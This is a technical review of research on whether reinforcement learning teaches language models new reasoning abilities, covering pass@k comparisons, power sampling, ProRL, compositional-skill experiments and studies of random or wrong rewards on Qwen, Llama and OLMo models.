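RL usually lowers entropy, so a trained model may have a lower pass@k at large k only because its answers are too similar. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC 2023, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness explains only part of the gap. The trained model may still use fewer strategies, since a higher temperature can change an answer's wording without changing its method.

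Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 during training slightly raised the RL-trained model's pass@k, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on newer models. They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO on DAPO's problem set, after removing duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems. They sampled 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

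| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before RL | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before RL | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

The base models caught up only at 256 attempts, where the 4B base model tied its RL-trained version and the 8B base model led its own by 1.5 points. Temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8 did not help the trained 4B model at 256 attempts. These results support the claim that RL added little coverage, but they are only weak evidence that it reduced coverage.

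### Answers cut off at the token limit

Every score also depends on how many tokens a model may write. If a base model often runs out of space, training it to finish sooner raises its score even if it reasons no better. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with their starting models and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing: the model more often reaches an answer before the limit.
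- Reliability: its finished answers are more often right.
- Reach: it solves problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts.

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and half of those are right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and 55% of those are right, for a score of 49.5%. If none of the gain comes from reach, finishing more answers accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.55 = 16.5 points, and reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 3 points.

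Reach needs a correction for chance, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Yang therefore calculates net reach by subtracting from reach the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight finished attempts.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of this gain disappeared when the starting models were given more tokens. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the 68% that the trained models had reached with 4,000. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, their accuracy rose from 38% to 59%, below the trained models' 65%.

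Yang also measured each pair at the token limit used in its RL training. Across all 20 pairs, physics scores rose by an average of 2.6 points from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from net reach. In the 16 pairs where the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the limit, the average gain was 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Net reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

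The study then rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. For 121 of them, Yang drew 56 more answers per problem from the starting model, which solved 87. Both models then answered the other 34 again. On 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed, and on nine, the two models' answers differed only in form. The remaining three were confirmed as solved only by the trained model. A reading of the 23 problems that were not resampled confirmed two more, for a total of five out of 144 (3.5%).

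This result provides little evidence about RL applied directly to a pretrained model, because all the starting models could already write long reasoning. Many could do so because of distillation, which may have given them abilities that RL would otherwise have had to add. The main physics set also excluded problems that another 8B model never solved, which limits how much reach could appear. But on 671 physics problems without that filter, net reach was also at most 1.8 points.

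The definition of reach is also strict. If the starting model never solved a problem but left at least one of its eight answers unfinished, any gain on that problem counted as finishing or reliability. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. Counting them as unsolved would raise net reach to 6.7 points for one model with unusually long RL training, but net reach would stay below 2 points for the other models in that check. Strict grading may have inflated the reliability gains. On 12 of 40 problems where the trained model did better, the two models' answers differed only in form or in how the grader treated them.

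### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL mostly makes a model's likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution:

new probability of an answer ∝ (base model's probability of the whole answer)^α

With α above 1, the power distribution shifts weight from improbable answers to probable ones. Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose that starting with token A leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.40, while starting with B leads to three answers with probabilities of 0.20 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so it favours A. The matching temperature setting squares the total probability of each first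 token, giving A a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.60² = 0.36, so it steers the model towards the three less probable answers.

Computing the new probabilities exactly would mean going through every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
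3. The program always accepts the new version if its probability, raised to the power α and corrected for how likely each rewrite was, is at least as high as the old one's. Otherwise it accepts the new version only some of the time.
4. After several such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

The method uses no training data and no verifier. Karan and Du report accuracy close to GRPO's on MATH500 and higher on HumanEval, a programming test outside the domain of the GRPO training. Pass@k was also much better than after RL. The repeated rewriting makes sampling slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

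Later results for power sampling were weaker. On MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered 18% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B, 19% for Qwen3-8B and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it didn't consistently improve on ordinary sampling. The sampler often failed on long answers. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the two papers used different models and the 8,192-token limit may have hurt the sampler on AIME.

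There is also reason to expect power sampling to do worse on hard problems. It favours answers to which the base model gives high probability, right or wrong, whereas RL uses information about which answers are right. If the most probable answer to a problem is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more often.

### A few changed tokens

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few high-entropy tokens. RL seems to act at similar places. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* calls this sparse policy selection, meaning that RL changes the model's choice at a few uncertain points and leaves its other choices unchanged.

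The paper compared four RL-trained models with their base models on MATH500 by recording which token each trained model would have preferred at each position in the base model's answer. The trained model preferred a different token at only about 1% to 4% of positions. That token was usually the base model's second or third choice, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions. Entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher at positions where the preferred tokens differed than elsewhere.

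In the same paper, replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed also recovered the trained model's exact accuracy. This result is not very informative, because both models always chose their most probable token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own answer almost by definition.

In a more informative version, Zhang and colleagues let the base model sample at random wherever the two models' top choices agreed. On the 120 AIME problems, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained 4B model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but these affected all the tokens that followed, and answers became nearly twice as long.

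They then tried to locate the source of the gain:

| Change to Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Always begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, and use the base model's own top token at each disagreement | 14.7 |
| Use the trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4 |
| Force "Wait" at fixed trigger points | 4.5 |

The trained model begins nearly every answer with "Alright", and copying that one word recovered about a third of the gain. Inserting "Wait", a typical sign of self-checking, at positions set by a fixed rule hurt performance. Most of the replaced tokens in a sample of successful answers were ordinary words. RL had apparently taught the model which continuation suits a particular context, and copying the model's habits did not reproduce that ability.

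The mixed system also kept much of the base model's variety. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. Drawing 92% of whole answers from the trained model and 8% from the base model gave only 61.5%. RL's useful token choices can therefore be separated, at least partly, from the loss of variety that came with them. The mixed system has to run both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for practical use.

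If RL changes so little, a cheaper procedure might make the same changes. ReasonMaxxer, the method from *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, needs only 20 answers to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves. Applied to Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 47.2% on six mathematics tests and cost about $5. The SimpleRL-Zoo model averaged 41.0% at an estimated $600, and Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged 48.5% at $6,300.

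This comparison probably overstates how well ReasonMaxxer performs relative to RL. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that RL raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by 53.8 points, but in the ReasonMaxxer tests the RL-trained Mistral model scored 7.6%, against 7.0% before RL. A gap this large suggests that the prompts or the grading did not suit some of the RL models.

ReasonMaxxer still learns from graded answers, with advantages computed as in GRPO. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only on correct answers raised MATH500 accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both correct and wrong answers raised it to 50.2%. A small amount of feedback can improve the base model substantially, but the model did need that feedback to improve.

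### Occasional success and reliable use

A base model that can sample a correct solution may not do so reliably. On AIME, the Qwen3-4B base model solves 20.8% of problems in at least one of four attempts (pass@4), about the same as the 19.8% that the RL-trained model solves in a single attempt (pass@1). But a user who doesn't already know the answer usually can't tell which of the base model's four attempts is correct.

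Without a verifier, one option is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 16 answers per problem from the base model. At least one answer was correct for 30% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 17%. A single answer from the trained model was correct 19% of the time.

Yang found a similar gap at the level of individual steps. Yang used language models to identify 26 steps that made the difference on problems where the trained model was right more often than its starting model. All 26 appeared in the starting model's samples, and 17 of them appeared in wrong answers that stated the step but did not follow it through.

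Small gains in reliability compound over a long solution. If a solution needs 10 independent steps and the model gets each right 90% of the time, it succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. With 100 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. Even with 256 attempts, the weaker model would have less than a 1% chance of solving the problem, so the improvement would look like a new ability on pass@256 even though the model had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

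## When can reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacks?

RL can add abilities when the base model already has the component skills and training gives it a way to reach a first correct answer. Most of the evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can control what a model knows before RL. On standard mathematics and code benchmarks, models have gained fewer solvable problems than they lost, even after very long RL runs.

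The main argument against the surfacing view is that its supporters stopped training too early and tested on familiar problems. In Yue and colleagues' controlled GRPO run, training lasted 450 steps and the problems probably resembled many in the base model's pretraining data. A much longer run on less familiar tasks might produce solutions that the base model never samples.

### ProRL and longer training

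NVIDIA tested this idea with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), introduced in May 2025. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. According to NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science problems, 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 types and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. It could earn partial credit on the programming problems and logic puzzles.

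NVIDIA used GRPO with DAPO's dynamic sampling and separate clipping limits, and kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The penalty stabilises training, but as the model changes, it can come to dominate the loss and slow progress. Whenever scores on a validation set fell or levelled off, NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and reset the optimiser. The eight runs took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total.

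ProRL raised average pass@1 by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code, 25.1 on science, 18.1 on instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Its first released version was trained for 2,000 steps and its second for 3,000. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that pass@k rose along with pass@1, and that the model did well on tasks where the base model had always failed.

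### Problems gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL with its starting model problem by problem. They drew 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem and 2,048 to each problem on the other main benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was correct. They ran the same comparison on other RL-trained models, sometimes with fewer answers.

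| Trained model | Solved before and after RL | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only, 256 answers) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

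After RL, every model had more newly unsolved problems than newly solved ones. For ProRL v2, 39 of the 48 newly solved problems were outside mathematics. OLMo 2 had the highest proportion of newly solved problems. Before RL, it solved a much smaller share of the mathematics problems than the other models did, so RL may add more to a weaker starting model.

The model may still solve a "lost" problem, but less often. Random variation also moves problems in and out of the solved group, but it should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL v1 had more than four times as many losses as gains.

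Lucky guesses may exaggerate the losses on some tests. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems and ProRL v1 solved 25. Wu and colleagues generally graded only the final answer, so a model whose answers vary widely could hit the right one by accident in 8,192 attempts. They found that the starting model's final answers varied more than ProRL's.

On two puzzle types, ProRL v1 beat its starting model on a single attempt but lost that lead when both models had many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL v1 succeeded on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL v1 scored 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL v1 reached only 30% and the starting model 40%.

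ProRL kept its lead on three tasks up to the largest number of attempts shown. The tasks were arc_1d (working out the rule that transforms a row of digits), boxnet (planning how to move boxes) and a 20-point version of graph colouring. These results are the best evidence that ProRL extended what the model could solve. But the starting model solved some of these problems too, and its coverage was still rising with more attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could often do the individual operations but rarely put a complete solution together.

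Some of the advantage NVIDIA reported for ProRL also came from formatting. The starting model often wrote a correct answer in a form the puzzle checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. ProRL had learned the expected form by training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and accepted more answer formats before counting gains and losses, so their results differ from NVIDIA's.

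Longer training doesn't reliably help a model gain more problems than it loses. Wu and colleagues followed a 300-step DAPO run that started from a 1.5B DeepSeek model. On OlympiadBench, the number of problems that only the trained model solved fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number that only the starting model solved rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate versions solved more problems than the starting model, but the final version solved fewer.

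### More rollouts after a plateau

ProRL's progress stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. Mathematics scores began to rise again, whereas further training with 16 rollouts lowered them.

The number of rollouts may matter because an update can make correct tokens less likely when no rollout contains them. When a batch earns a positive total reward, the update raises the probability of tokens in successful answers and tends to lower the probability of all unsampled tokens, including correct ones. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 independent samples 85% of the time, but from 512 samples only 0.6% of the time. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small groups of samples made some correct tokens less likely, but very large groups did not.

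The same effect could explain why RL loses some solutions while reinforcing others. It also means a plateau can result from the training settings. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, for example, larger batches raised the performance ceiling. But higher scores in mathematics don't show that the model solved problems it could never solve before RL. To show that, researchers need tasks on which they know what the model could do beforehand.

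### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a task from 25 functions that change strings of text. The functions have meaningless names, so a model can't guess from the names what they do. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts « and » around each character, so func_15(func_16("aabb")) gives «a»«b». The model must predict the output without running any code.

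Training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the function definitions and wrote out how each function transformed an input. The researchers removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so that it had to memorise what each name meant.
2. The model trained with GRPO on problems that showed only the function names. It earned a reward only if the final string was correct.

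The second stage used one set of functions and the test used another. The model had learned all 25 separately, but it had never practised combining the ones in the test. The researchers compared GRPO on single functions, GRPO on pairs of functions and rejection sampling on the same pairs. Accuracy on the held-out functions was approximately as follows, in percent:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
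|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Rejection sampling on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| GRPO on pairs | 64 | 27 |

The model trained with GRPO on pairs also reached about 15% on four functions, although it had never trained on more than two.

Greater reliability on single functions can't explain this result. GRPO on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If each step succeeded independently, the model should have solved about 73% (0.9³) of three-function chains, but it solved almost none. More than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for example by analysing only one of the functions. After GRPO on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

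After GRPO training on a mixture of single functions and pairs, the model's lead over its starting version on the harder five-function problems grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues found on mathematics.

GRPO could begin learning because the starting model already solved some two-function problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer 57% of the time. Reinforcing correct answers taught the model a general procedure for combining functions, which also worked on longer chains that it had almost never solved before.

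The skill also transferred to Countdown, the arithmetic game from the earlier experiments on reasoning habits. After Yuan and colleagues taught the model basic Countdown skills, it solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. RL on combined string functions raised this to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no basic Countdown training failed completely.

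Other experiments also indicate that training must include problems that require combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on those skills but usually failed when a problem required combining two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills wasn't enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

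*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter requirement using chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. If earlier supervised training had included two-part chains, RL improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose first stage contained only single functions. One possible reason is that *Select and Improve* started RL on chains of at least three parts, which may have been too hard for the model to solve even occasionally. Starting RL on two-part chains would test this.

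Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4B model scored 40.3% after RL on the original problems and 69.4% after RL on linked pairs, while a 30B model scored 58.5% and 78.4%. These scores are averages over eight answers, so they show better performance on longer chains but not whether the starting models could ever have solved them.

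### A task with no successes at the start

The starting model in the string experiment sometimes succeeded, so Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, differ in looking for tasks on which the starting model never succeeds. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots according to coloured tape. The original solutions existed only as images, so the researchers invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles. The prompt explains the language, but the model can't have seen programs written in it before.

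The main experiment used puzzles in which the model must build a factory that accepts only tapes with a given colour sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before RL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and after RL it solved all of them.

Even with a pass@128 of zero, from no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%. That would be far too low for ordinary sampling to be useful, and GRPO made no progress when only complete solutions were rewarded.

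GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every rollout scores 0. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 600 groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct program. PPO may still lower the probability of failed answers, but a failure doesn't show which of the many untried programs would work.

Sun and colleagues got past this point by changing the reward. Each puzzle has several test cases, and for the first 100 or so steps the reward was the fraction of cases the model's program passed. A program that passed 6 of 10 cases then got a positive advantage over one that passed 3. Improvement under this reward soon stopped, but by then a few programs, fewer than 1%, had started to pass every test.

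The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.1% would give about three correct programs every four steps. When only one of a puzzle's 16 rollouts succeeds, it has an advantage of +3.87, compared with −0.26 for each failure, so even a few successes can have a strong effect.

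This is the clearest example of RL taking a model from no observed successes to reliable ones. The model wrote every program itself, without solutions from a stronger model. However, the partial scores gave it more information than a final pass-or-fail result would, so the experiment supports RL with a carefully chosen reward, not RL on every task with a verifier. The same warm-up failed on a harder group of Manufactoria puzzles, where no program ever passed all the tests.

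The model's learning also had limits. In another part of DELTA, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls, training separately on features such as gravity and moving containers. Its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on test problems that combined two features, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as special starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path. *OMEGA* likewise found almost no success on mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

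### Other ways to reach a first success

Partial credit requires a task that a program can grade in parts. ProRL used partial credit for code and logic puzzles, and its largest gains were on the puzzles. For mathematics, a checker can grade the intermediate steps if it has the correct ones to compare them with.

An easier set of problems can also provide the first successes, but it has to teach the right skill. Sun and colleagues tried two training sequences that started with basic puzzles and ended with the same colour-sequence puzzles. In between, one used puzzles about matching patterns, and the other used puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits and compared numbers. The two intermediate sets were about equally hard, but only pattern matching, which resembles the final task much more closely, led to success on the final puzzles.

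Supervised examples can serve the same purpose. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on chains of four string functions. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy, while a supervised warm-up on combined functions reached about 40%. RL then raised that to about 50% with half the token budget of RL alone. On an easier set of functions, the warm-up reached 48% and RL raised that to 61%. Most of the new ability therefore came from the supervised stage.

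Hints shorten the part of a solution that the model must find for itself. Suppose a model finds the first half of a solution 1% of the time and can finish from there 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,000 attempts, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer. If the prompt includes the first half, the figure rises to 81%. The model must eventually learn the first half too, so training has to shorten the hint over time. STaR used another kind of hint by showing its model correct answers.

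Pass@k training changes the objective from pass@1 to pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem that the model solves with probability p. The benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this is 7.5 when p = 0.01 and 0.06 when p = 0.5, so the harder problem gets about 120 times the weight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the harder problem more weight, but only by a factor of five. Pass@k training puts less weight on problems the model can already solve, and so may preserve more varied answers. But it still can't learn from a group of answers if none is correct, because the group scores zero for every value of k.

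### How much the base model must already know

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran the clearest test of what pretraining has to provide in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems. Because they generated all the data, they knew exactly which problems each model had seen. They counted an answer as correct only if the result and every reasoning step were correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

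In the first experiment, the pretraining problems required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

- On tests with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems it trained on.
- RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both in that range and on tests with 15 to 20. The largest gain was 42 points.
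- Gains disappeared when the RL problems were too far beyond the pretraining range.

The base model solved some of the 11-to-14-operation problems within 128 attempts but almost none of the longer ones. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the first range the model's edge of competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They argue that this reconciles the opposing findings. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while the experiments that found new abilities used unfamiliar tasks at the edge of competence. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend training on problems that a model fails on one attempt but solves when given many, and choosing new problems as the model improves.

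In the second experiment, the models were pretrained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. The experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used the second setting. RL then trained the models on both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models didn't learn to apply the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, they did, even for problems with 20 operations.

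One percent of the 10 billion tokens would still be 100 million tokens, and the threshold may differ for larger models and natural text. The result does show that a model can need basic experience in a setting before RL can apply reasoning learned elsewhere, much as Yuan and colleagues found with Countdown.

Mid-training can supply some of that preparation. For the same total compute, the best combination of mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving RL a small share of the compute worked best for pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a larger share worked better on the hardest ones. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added 4 to 5 points of pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

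Researchers can't yet make this kind of comparison for the most capable systems. Frontier models have solved open problems in mathematics, so their training as a whole can produce results that weren't in any textbook. But these solutions don't show how much RL contributed and how much came from pretraining. To determine that, researchers would need developers to publish the corresponding base model's results on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same tools.

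## Which models improve when the rewards are random or wrong?

Qwen2.5-Math models improve the most when rewards are random or wrong. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models gain from some faulty rewards but not clearly from random ones, and Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stay level or get worse. The main exceptions in later work are OLMo models partway through mid-training.

Experiments with random or wrong rewards test how much the gains from RL depend on rewarding correct answers. If RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a reward might raise the model's score even if it doesn't favor correct answers. A random reward is the extreme case, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it.

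### Five reward rules on one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models with GRPO on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR project, changing only the rule for giving rewards. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems, and the training program made eight updates from those 1,024 answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH500. Its scores after 300 steps, in percent, were:

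| Reward rule | Answers that earn a reward of 1 | MATH500 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the reference answer | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the base model's most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match a chosen wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a 50% chance | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something inside a "boxed" command | 63.2 | 13.8 |

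Random rewards therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Shao and colleagues kept the figures for both gains when they revised the paper in February 2026.

For the majority vote, the base model answered each training problem 64 times before RL began, and its most common answer served as the reference, right or wrong. The wrong-answer rule used the same votes but kept only the problems on which the vote was wrong, so a correct answer earned nothing. The format rule checked only whether the model had put its final answer in a box, as instructed.

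Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding wrong answers can help. Many of the rewarded wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. An answer must also be complete and readable to earn the reward, so the reward partly encourages proper formatting.

The random rule has neither advantage. With 16 coin tosses per problem, almost every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so the model keeps receiving updates. Only chance determines which answers those updates reinforce. Reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in each step would contain a rewarded answer. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

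The ranking of the faulty rewards depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward, but by step 300 the random reward was ahead. In the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert reports different gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Correct rewards rank first in both sets of results.

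### Ten models from three families

The other nine models had the same training and the same five rules. In this table, "SFT" and "Instruct" mark instruction-tuned models.

| Model | MATH500 before RL (%) | Format and wrong-answer rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | Large gains | Large gain |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | Large gains | Gain, but only after about 100 steps |
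| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | Clear gains | No clear gain |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | Clear gains | No clear gain |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | Worse | Roughly flat |
| Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B | – | Little gain or a loss | Little gain or a loss |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8 each | Little gain or a loss | Little gain or a loss |

The models outside the Qwen family improved with RL only when the reward carried information about the answer. Both OLMo 2 models improved substantially with correct rewards, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct and majority-vote rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost as much without an informative reward as with one.

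Smaller models benefited less from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained only 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more pretraining knowledge that RL can bring out.

Even within the Qwen family, two models that had already been through RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, barely improved under any reward rule tested, including correct rewards. Earlier training had probably already produced the easy gains, so failure to improve under random rewards doesn't always mean that a model lacked useful habits to amplify.

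The gains also shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and about 10 from each of the format, wrong-answer and random rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards clearly led, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The 2025 problems are newer than all ten models, so the models can't have memorised them, and the smaller gains on these problems are one reason some researchers suspect contamination. But Shao and colleagues caution that on such small tests, differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

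### Python that never runs

Shao and colleagues looked at how the models wrote their answers to find out what the faulty rewards were strengthening. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code. The researchers call this "code reasoning". For example, when asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program, predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the exact answer, 3√13.

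The model's habit of using Python may come from worked solutions with code in its pretraining data. In a few examples, the model still used Python after the researchers changed the numbers in a problem, but switched to ordinary language when they reworded it.

Using Python was associated with correct answers in some models but not in others. The last column shows the results of forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

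| Model | Answers with Python (%) | Accuracy with Python (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Change when forced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | – | 3.0 | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0 | – | 9.0 | −1.2 |
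| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | −28.6 |

(One table in the paper puts Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without Python at 35.0%, but only the 28.0% in its main text fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

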